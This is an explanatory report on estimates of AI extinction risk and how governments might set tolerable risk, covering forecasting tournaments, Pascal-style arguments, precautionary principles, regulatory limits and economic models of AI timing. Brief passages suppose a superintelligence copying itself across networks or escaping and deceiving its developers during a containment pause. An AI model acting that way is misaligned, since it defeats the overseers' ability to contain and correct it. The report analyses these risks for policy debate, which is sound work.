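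These results weaken the superforecasters' estimate to the extent that it depended on slow progress. The superforecasters also gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with the experts' 9 percent. But a forecaster can be wrong about when powerful AI will arrive and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts on the relevant subject were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in green technology. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views of the long-term risks, so the results don't show which group to trust about extinction.

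The speed of progress also affected estimates in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of an expert panel in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within a five-year period. The median expert put that chance at 2 percent if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

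The second figure is more relevant to deciding whether to build a superintelligence because it is conditional on powerful AI existing, unlike the overall totals in *AI Survival Stories*. But the panel's definition of catastrophe includes disasters that most people would survive, so its figure for extinction alone would have to be lower. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

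### Individual estimates

The most widely quoted estimates come from individual researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he called that range a gut feeling. He reasoned that people still build these systems and, with enough research, might find a way to build them so that they never want to harm us.

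In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His reason was that researchers had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and weren't clearly on track to find one. The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was giving a personal view and considered the risk from current models low.

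Hubinger's figure is more alarming than the median in AI Impacts' survey, because the main survey question had no deadline. A 10 percent risk every decade would compound to 65 percent over a century, but he may be thinking mainly of a one-time risk from the first superintelligence.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he compared it to a coin toss in an interview for Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk. That figure could reflect either complete uncertainty or a detailed argument, and *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time frame. In the same interview series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10 percent or more and called that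 absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

Some researchers who share these concerns avoid giving a figure. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A percentage alone would not have conveyed how soon he thinks this could happen.

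### The case against using these estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable for governments to use. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and think each fails in this case.

One way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is to count similar past events, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these comparisons shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

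Another way to estimate the probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids without having observed such an impact, because they have recorded thousands of small ones and know how size relates to frequency. Nobody knows of a comparable law for AI accidents. Ord and colleagues suggest testing an estimate of an extreme risk against smaller, more common disasters when it also predicts those. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made such a prediction. Its median expert sees a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The outcome will test that forecast, but it will reveal little about the risk of extinction without a theory that connects such events to extinction.

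The estimates rest on personal judgment. The tournament participants' written reasons show that they mostly speculated much as anyone else might, without quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. This may be true of AI researchers, but it is a weaker objection to the superforecasters, who gave low estimates and badly underestimated progress in AI.

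Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records, which might otherwise justify trust in judgments nobody can explain, are almost useless for detecting people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95 percent chance of getting the better score.

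That number is so large because the two forecasters in the example predict different events, so chance affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If they predicted the same events, about 80,000 would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1 percent. Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of 30 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts look doubtful, because correct forecasts would produce that result only 4 percent of the time. The main disagreement about AI is between figures such as 0.4 percent and 10 percent, so the scoring problem is less serious than the example suggests.

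Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about past events is harder to answer. They point out that nobody would believe a successful election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Skill at predicting other events may not carry over to predicting extinction, and the tournament provides no evidence that it does.

### Deciding without an estimate

Defenders of these estimates can reply that a government has to act on some view of the risk even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a town could spend $1 million on a wall that would prevent $200 million of damage in a flood. If the council compares only average costs, it should reject the wall only if the chance of a flood during the wall's lifetime is below 0.5 percent. Councilors who vote against the wall because nobody can estimate the chance are still acting as if it were below that figure. Likewise, whether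 a government allows or forbids companies to build a superintelligence, it acts as if it had judged whether the risk is acceptable.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify them. This is a serious argument when the restricted activity endangers only the people who choose it. It is much weaker for superintelligence, because permitting it would endanger everyone, including people who reasonably reject the belief that it is safe.

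The reply about implicit estimates doesn't make the experts' figures more accurate, however. It also doesn't require a precise figure, because the council needs to know only whether the chance of a flood is above or below 0.5 percent. Similarly, the tournament's median expert and median superforecaster both put the risk above 0.1 percent, so their disagreement doesn't affect the case for a safety measure that would be worthwhile at that level. If a measure would be worthwhile only above 2 percent, the choice depends on which of them is right.

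## Whether any non-zero probability is enough to decide policy

If any probability of catastrophe above zero is enough to forbid building a superintelligence, the disagreement among forecasters does not affect the policy. The ban would follow whether the right figure is 0.4 percent or 10 percent, and nobody can show that it is exactly zero.

### The premise that does the work

In *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben models the case against creating advanced AI on Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that any chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. Leben replaces the infinite gain with an infinite loss. For a superintelligence, an argument of this kind has five premises:

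1. Building a superintelligence has a probability above zero of causing a catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe would be an infinite loss, or one so bad that no benefit could justify any chance of it.
3. The benefits of a superintelligence would be finite.
4. Not building a superintelligence has no chance of leading to a catastrophe.
5. Governments should forbid an activity when its risks outweigh its benefits.

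The conclusion is that governments should forbid building a superintelligence. The argument depends mainly on the premise that the loss is infinite or can't be traded against any benefit, so no number of lives saved could justify the risk. Without that premise, governments would have to calculate an expected value, which is like expected loss but includes benefits. A machine with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would then be well worth building if it would otherwise save a million lives.

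In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) add up destruction over all the time it lasts. They therefore count extinction, which lasts forever, as an infinite loss, while they call potential gains "necessarily finite". But a benefit that lasted forever would be infinite by the same reasoning. Humanity would also probably not have lasted forever anyway. If other dangers carry a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, humanity can expect about 100 more centuries, and losing them would be a vast but finite loss.

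Infinite losses also make it impossible to compare dangers. A one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 99 percent chance of one, so safety work that reduced the risk from 99 percent to one in a trillion would achieve nothing. Supporters of a ban could avoid this result by ranking options by their probability of catastrophe and considering benefits only when those probabilities are equal. Safety work would then be worthwhile, but people would have to give up any benefit for even the smallest reduction in risk. A government would have to withhold a cure for malaria if there were one chance in 10^20 that someone saved by the cure would start a war that ended humanity.

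Leben's own version is less strict because he considers only risks that pass a "plausibility threshold", so not every probability above zero is decisive. He suggests that the chemist Otto Rössler's fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole may not have passed this threshold.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Similar problems arise when the stakes are finite but very large. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet anyway and promises to use magic to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will keep his promise, which gives the offer an expected value of 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over. Yudkowsky had named the problem earlier.

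*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub, where a stranger wants a free pint of beer. This version relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future, rather than on magic. A government that accepted such reasoning would be easy to manipulate, because anyone could stop a new library or railway by describing a barely possible way it could lead to the end of the world.

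Economists met a related difficulty in studying climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard published what he called a "dismal theorem", which rests on two assumptions. The first is that the probability of extreme warming has a fat-tailed distribution, meaning it falls only slowly as the warming gets worse, because limited data can't rule out very bad outcomes. The second is that the harm from losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero, as it does in a formula economists often use. Under these assumptions, the calculated value of guaranteeing a little extra income in the future can be infinite, which would imply that society should give up almost everything it has today to provide it.

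For a simpler example, suppose a disaster kills one person with probability 1/2, two people with probability 1/4, four with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds half a death to the expected loss, so if the number of deaths has no limit, the expected loss is infinite. But there are only about eight billion people, and with that limit the expected loss is about 17 lives. Weitzman also avoided an infinite expected loss by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, but the answer then depended heavily on the limit he chose. The economist William Nordhaus objected that without a limit, society would pay any amount to avoid even an infinitesimal chance of losing all its income.

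It is hard to find a theory that handles such cases well. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years for a further 0.1 percent reduction in the chance, and continues with similar offers. After 50,000 trades the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years, but it has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so its owner almost certainly dies that night.

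Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unwelcome results. Under a timid theory, sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, justifies a tiny fall in the chance of winning it. Under a reckless theory, a guaranteed good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough prize. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Francis, in *Summary*, gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper rather than risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because tomorrow's lottery ticket might win.

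The same choice arises for losses. Under a reckless theory, it is better to accept a certain harm than to run a tiny risk of a sufficiently larger one, but the possible loss may have to grow as its probability shrinks. The policy claim is more extreme because it treats a single loss, such as human extinction, as decisive however small its probability.

A natural way to avoid recklessness is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some limit, but the result depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose a superintelligence could cause extinction in 100,000 different ways, each with a probability of one in ten million. A government that ignored anything below one in a million would ignore all of them, although their combined risk is 1 percent. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that groups the most extreme outcomes and ignores them only if their combined probability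 is small enough, so a government using it would not overlook the 1 percent risk.

But even the improved version is timid, and timid theories have strange consequences of their own. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save ten times as many, but in one of every 100 cases where it would have worked, it will save only 999. This is plainly an improvement. The engineer then offers another tenfold increase if the machine saves one fewer person in those cases, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an enormous number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may have to rank it no higher than the original machine, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen by a tenth of a percentage point.

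Critics therefore can't reject the policy claim just because it has absurd consequences, since the alternatives have some too. But these paradoxes depend on arbitrarily small probabilities, and most warnings about AI involve much larger ones.

### Ordinary small risks

People routinely deal with fairly small risks without any special theory. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airliners have at least two engines, and pilots train for engine failures in simulators and plan for one before takeoff. Astronomers search for asteroids that could devastate the planet, though the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Some people concerned about AI therefore argue that risks of one in a million or more call for ordinary prudence. The probability in Bostrom's story is ten billion times smaller than one in a million.

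*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes a similar reply. People working in AI safety gave the author estimates of 10, 20 or 50 percent, and occasionally 99 percent, for human extinction in the next decade. The author doubts these figures and would guess about 1 percent, but points out that this is also a normal probability, roughly the chance that a person has red hair.

The evidence for a probability may matter as much as its size. If astronomers calculated a one-in-a-trillion risk from long records of asteroids, spending a little money to reduce it could be reasonable. The victim in the mugging has made up his number, which could be wrong by a factor of billions. Estimates of the risk from AI are much larger than his, but they also rest on judgments that are hard to check, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain. That is a reason to doubt the estimates, but it doesn't make acting on them Pascalian.

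A reader of the essay suggests a better version of the Pascal objection. Even if the risk from AI is large, the chance that any one person will change it may be extremely small. This could matter to someone choosing a career, but it matters less to a government, whose decision to allow or forbid a superintelligence could change the risk considerably.

The reply that AI risk isn't Pascalian depends on the probability of catastrophe being fairly large, so it doesn't support the claim that any non-zero probability is enough to decide policy. Someone who favors a ban because the risk is 10 percent would have a much weaker case if the risk were one in a billion.

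### Ruin and repeated bets

The most serious argument for a strict rule is about losses that leave no chance to continue. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets everything on a coin toss that triples the money on heads and loses it all on tails. Each dollar bet returns $1.50 on average, and after 20 tosses the average fortune is more than 3,000 times the starting stake. But the gambler has less than one chance in a million of having any money left. The average is high only because someone who won all 20 tosses would have about 3.5 billion times the starting stake.

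Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about improbable events, and his co-authors call such a total and irreversible loss "ruin". They argue that comparing average costs and benefits is the wrong method when humanity itself could be ruined. A one-in-10,000 risk may seem reasonable if people take it only once, but the same reasoning would justify taking the next one. After about 6,900 such risks, the cumulative chance of ruin passes 50 percent. They therefore want policymakers to treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

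Taleb and colleagues also argue that a good safety record is weak evidence when harm is fat-tailed. Human weight has thin tails, so no person weighs as much as ten average adults. But one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined, because wealth has fat tails, and one disaster can likewise do more damage than all earlier ones together. Before the financial crash of 2008, banks had become so dependent on one another that a failure could spread through the whole system, but years of calm hid the danger. They conclude that doubts about a scientific model call for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

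They would apply their rule only where harm is fat-tailed and could spread through a whole system. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because the damage from an accident would be local, but include genetically modified crops because the plants can spread, breed with wild ones and enter much of the food supply. They don't discuss AI, but a superintelligence that could copy itself across computer networks would seem to meet their criteria at least as well as these crops do.

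However, the argument from ruin depends on taking risks repeatedly. A society that took a single one-in-10,000 risk would have a 99.99 percent chance of surviving it. It could also limit the total risk it takes, instead of judging each risk separately. If the danger from superintelligence comes mainly from creating the first one, there may be few risks to add up. The argument is much stronger if the danger continues for as long as such systems exist, unless the yearly risk falls fast enough to keep the total small.

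Taleb and colleagues' rule is also less strict than their mathematics. They would allow an action once there is "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe, and they treat some risks as practically zero because life has survived trillions of natural variations. But near-certainty leaves some probability of ruin, and if ruin is an infinite loss, any such probability should rule the action out. If ruin is a finite loss, their rule requires very strong evidence of safety, which developers could in principle provide.

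### Whether precaution forbids everything

Their rule is a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict an activity when serious harm is possible but unproven. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because precautions create risks too. He describes such a principle as "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". For example, a regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from unknown side effects but leaves them with the disease. If any risk of serious harm is enough to forbid a decision, the regulator may neither approve the drug nor reject it.

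Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. Neither decision about the drug could end civilization, so their rule would allow either one. They respond similarly to the objection that the principle would stop anyone from crossing a road. A pedestrian's mistake doesn't cause everyone else to make the same one, and people can reduce the danger by looking first. Limiting the principle to ruin prevents paralysis in ordinary cases, but not when every option carries some chance of ruin.

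Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the principle. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, this would let governments act before anyone had proved a system dangerous, but they would still have to work out whether a ban was cost-effective.

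The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Precautionary Principles* contrasts the Rio Declaration with the stronger Wingspread statement of 1998, which puts the burden of proof on people who propose a risky activity. No AI developer could prove that the risk is zero, and if developers have to prove only that it is low enough, someone must still set the threshold.

Another version uses a decision rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on events, and another is worth 15 or 5, maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5. It does so even if each option has a 99 percent chance of its better outcome, which makes the second option worth more than twice as much on average.

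The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, the riskier options could have unacceptable but realistic results, and people care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Superintelligence plausibly meets the first condition. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because supporters of the technology hope it will cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. The cautious option must also guarantee something acceptable. If an engineered disease could cause extinction in a world without superintelligence, then building superintelligence and forgoing it have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

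David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. A reasonable measure is, among other things, effective, affordable and proportionate to the threat. This version avoids paralysis. It could still justify a ban, but only after governments had considered how strong the arguments for the danger were and how well the ban would work.

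According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, most philosophers who defend the principle as a decision rule accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. To allow these trade-offs, the rule must either set a threshold below which a risk doesn't count or treat some differences in risk as too small to matter.

### Many steps below the threshold

A threshold works badly if developers add risk in small steps. Suppose a government forbids any project that adds more than 1 in 1,000 to the chance of human extinction, and each new AI model adds 1 in 10,000. The government would permit every model, but after 100 of them the total risk would be about 1 percent, ten times the limit for a single project.

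In *Time for caution*, Thoma (2022) argues that a precautionary principle is effective against risks that accumulate like this only if it governs a series of decisions over time. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies this problem of scope to AI in a response to *AI Survival Stories*. A slightly more advanced system adds little danger by itself and may improve medicine or public services, so the principle probably supports building it. If decision-makers consider all such systems together, the principle probably supports caution. The principle doesn't determine which scope is right, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose the narrow one because their thinking about climate change has been short-term.

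Even a government that tried to consider the whole series of models could take too much risk. The threshold is likely to be vague, so no single model will clearly cross it. Thoma also warns that people may ignore risks they have already survived. After 50 models without a disaster, a government might decide that only future risks matter and start counting again from zero. If it did this repeatedly, it would never reach its limit, however much risk it took in total.

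The amount of harm can also build up in steps. Before the financial crisis, a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so individual shortages caused no alarm while reserves shrank throughout the system. Vredenburgh fears that AI systems could make economies, governments and armed forces fragile in a similar way, even if each system seems harmless when it is introduced. To reduce this risk, she recommends testing how well whole systems withstand shocks, as central banks now do.

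The policy claim sets the limit on risk at zero. Every step that adds any risk exceeds that limit, so developers can't evade the rule by dividing their work into smaller steps. But the rule also forbids trivial steps, such as making a slightly faster chip or writing a clearer textbook on machine learning, because these add something to the chance that someone will eventually build a superintelligence. A limit on total risk would prevent the evasion and still allow trivial steps, provided regulators kept counting systems that had done no harm toward the total.

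### The risk from a ban

The argument for the policy claim assumes that not building a superintelligence carries no risk of catastrophe. Leben points out that humanity might need superintelligent AI to survive some other danger. He reasons that if extinction is plausible both with and without such AI, the two infinite losses cancel out. The choice then depends on the ordinary benefits, which he thinks clearly favor building it.

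This objection defeats the policy claim, but Leben's own conclusion doesn't follow. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so the infinite losses from building and not building the AI don't cancel. If they did, building the AI would be the better choice even if it had a 99 percent chance of killing everyone and not building it had a 1 percent chance. The obvious reason to reject that choice is that 99 percent is much higher than 1 percent, but that difference doesn't affect a calculation with infinite losses.

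A ban could contribute to a catastrophe by depriving people of protection that AI might provide against pandemics, asteroids and other dangers. Enforcing it could also be dangerous. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an unauthorized data center with an airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. A ban could drive development into secret laboratories with weaker safeguards, or require surveillance that a dictator could later use to stay in power.

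Taleb and colleagues generally prefer stopping a dangerous activity to adding a new intervention, which may create systemic risks of its own. A ban on superintelligence would do both, since it would be enforced through a new worldwide system.

Taleb and colleagues face a similar objection from supporters of genetically modified crops, who argue that people might starve without them. They compare this argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and say there are safer ways to provide food, such as turning less American corn into fuel. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can likewise argue that narrow AI tools, which Yampolskiy would still allow, could help develop vaccines and track asteroids. Allowing these tools would make the ban less dangerous, but would not reduce its risk to zero.

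Advocates of a ban also reply that the risk from AI is much larger than the risk from asteroids. The chance of a devastating asteroid impact this century is at most about one in a million, while many researchers put the risk from AI at 10 percent or more. Engineered diseases and nuclear war are more likely than such an impact, but people who think superintelligence would kill everyone by default still consider it far more dangerous than either. This is a reasonable defense of a ban, but it makes the case depend on how large each risk is.

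Suppose, for example, that a ban has a 30 percent chance of failing, in which case someone builds a superintelligence anyway, and that the ban itself adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe through war or lost protection. If building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk, the total risk with the ban is about 4 percent, so the ban is much safer. But the ban slightly raises the total risk, to about 1.3 percent, if building one carries a risk of only 1 percent. The two options are equally risky when the risk from building is about 1.4 percent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was above that figure and the superforecasters' was below it, although neither group was assuming that anyone would build a superintelligence.

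## How a tolerable level of risk is set

A government that accepts some risk has to decide how much. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power and other industries have set such limits for decades. Some limits are probabilities, while others require companies to keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth.

### Limits for aircraft and reactors

American and European regulators used the accident record to set the airliner limit of one failure per billion flight hours for each kind of catastrophic failure. Earlier aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident caused by system failures per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds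 of failure and divided the allowance equally among them.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of death that people living near a plant already face from other accidents. Accidents killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal allows about 5 deaths a year for every 10 million people living near a plant. The commission has a similar goal for cancer deaths and also uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

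In both cases, regulators began with a risk that people already lived with and decided how much a new machine could add.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators combine numerical limits with a duty to keep improving. The duty goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner named Edwards, who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The National Coal Board argued that shoring up every roadway would be too expensive. The Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers now call a risk that meets this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

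The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out the numerical limits in 2001. It normally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, unacceptable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, companies may run the risk only if they have made it as low as reasonably practicable.

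*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that ALARP could help with AI systems that might cause an existential catastrophe, whose severity appears to be infinite. Under ALARP, the person responsible for the system could still deploy it once the cost of further safety measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But if the harm really is infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate to even the smallest reduction in its probability. ALARP therefore works only if people agree to treat an existential catastrophe as a finite loss.

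Even then it would be very demanding. British officials value the prevention of one death at roughly £2 million. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of £16 quadrillion, and a measure that cut the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth £16 billion. Reducing the probability from 10 percent to 9 percent would be worth £160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. A developer could hardly claim that such a measure was too expensive. A company also can't defend a risk above HSE's upper limit by showing that further reductions are impractical.

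### From 50 deaths to eight billion

HSE's limits give very different results for extinction, depending on which one a government applies. If a superintelligence had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit for the public. But the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year, and the cumulative risk of extinction over a century would be about 1 percent.

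HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once: an accident that kills at least 50 people at a single industrial site should have a yearly probability of no more than 1 in 5,000. At that limit, an accident that kills exactly 50 people has an expected loss of 0.01 lives a year. If a government allowed the same expected loss from an accident that would kill eight billion people, the yearly probability could be no higher than one in 800 billion. That is 80 million times stricter than the limit for individuals and at least 800 times lower than the yearly chance that an asteroid will devastate the planet.

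Dutch planners have used an even stricter rule for industrial sites, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. Extended to human extinction, the rule would allow a probability of less than 2 in 10^23 a year. Nobody could show that a superintelligence met either limit, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than the limit.

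Regulators designed these rules for disasters that leave survivors, who can tighten a limit that proves too lax. Extinction would leave nobody to tighten it and would prevent all later generations from existing. HSE's limits on individual risk do not include the loss of those generations, and neither does a calculation that includes only the deaths of the eight billion people alive today.

The limits also don't specify how large a benefit would justify a higher risk. Supporters of superintelligence expect it to bring far greater benefits than a chemical plant, and two economic models are meant to account for those benefits.

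### How much risk economic growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones weighed faster growth against extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published the following year. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed risk of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

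yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year, so Jones sets the value at 6. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the expected loss is 6 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so society should use the AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and society should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

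As people become richer, they have more to lose by dying and an extra dollar matters less to them. At a 1 percent risk, society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

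If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years. By then people would consume 55 times as much, but they would have faced a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the cumulative risk has reached 4 percent.

In a second model, society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The following table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

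| Benefit of AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can add only so much to a person's well-being, so even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk. When γ is 1 or below, well-being keeps rising without limit as consumption grows, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing. Longer lives justify much larger risks because a year of life saved from disease directly offsets a year lost to extinction.

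Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way, but many people would consider extinction much worse and would accept less risk than the table shows.

The model also compares only two options, using AI now and never using it. This limitation matters most when Jones gives more weight to the future. If AI brings unlimited consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because later generations would live longer too. But those generations could also live longer if people waited and built a safer system, and Jones notes that delay may be the best choice while research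 can still lower the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes the option of a pause. Its original code searched for the best pause incorrectly, and in the corrected results, pausing is worthwhile in some cases where it was not before.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Nick Bostrom focuses on delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Hunt and Yampolskiy had used, and instead compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with heart disease, who may die in surgery but will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and aging that Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure.

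He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately with a probability x of killing everyone would increase life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the size of the medical benefit. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

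The 97 percent figure also applies only if the alternative is never to build a superintelligence. If safety research is making progress, people can delay the launch instead, although some of them will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the chance of dying in any year before the launch is about 2.5 percent. If launching today carried a 20 percent risk, waiting a year would have to cut that risk to below about 18 percent to increase life expectancy, because the improvement has to make up for the deaths during that year.

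Bostrom varied the starting risk and the speed of safety research in his model. When the risk is low, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible. At higher risks, it is usually best to wait, but for less than ten years. A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. Never launching is the best choice only when the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it.

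He expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore often favors developing quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on developers containing the system while they study it. If it could escape or deceive them during the pause, much of the danger would come before full deployment.

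Bostrom finds that a longer delay is better if people care less about the distant future, or if they value an extra year less when they already expect a long life. Medical progress without superintelligence could have a larger effect. If deaths from aging were about to fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people could still expect to be alive then.

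### Who consents and who counts

A surgical patient chooses the risk and receives the benefit, whereas the developers of a superintelligence would choose the risk for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive draws a similar distinction when it allows workers to run ten times the risk it allows the public, partly because workers choose their jobs and are paid for them.

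People also differ in what they have to gain. Suppose a superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. A 20-year-old who expects to live another 60 years should accept at most a 25 percent risk of death for that gain, while an 80-year-old who expects another eight years should accept up to 71 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are badly off would favor an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less time to wait.

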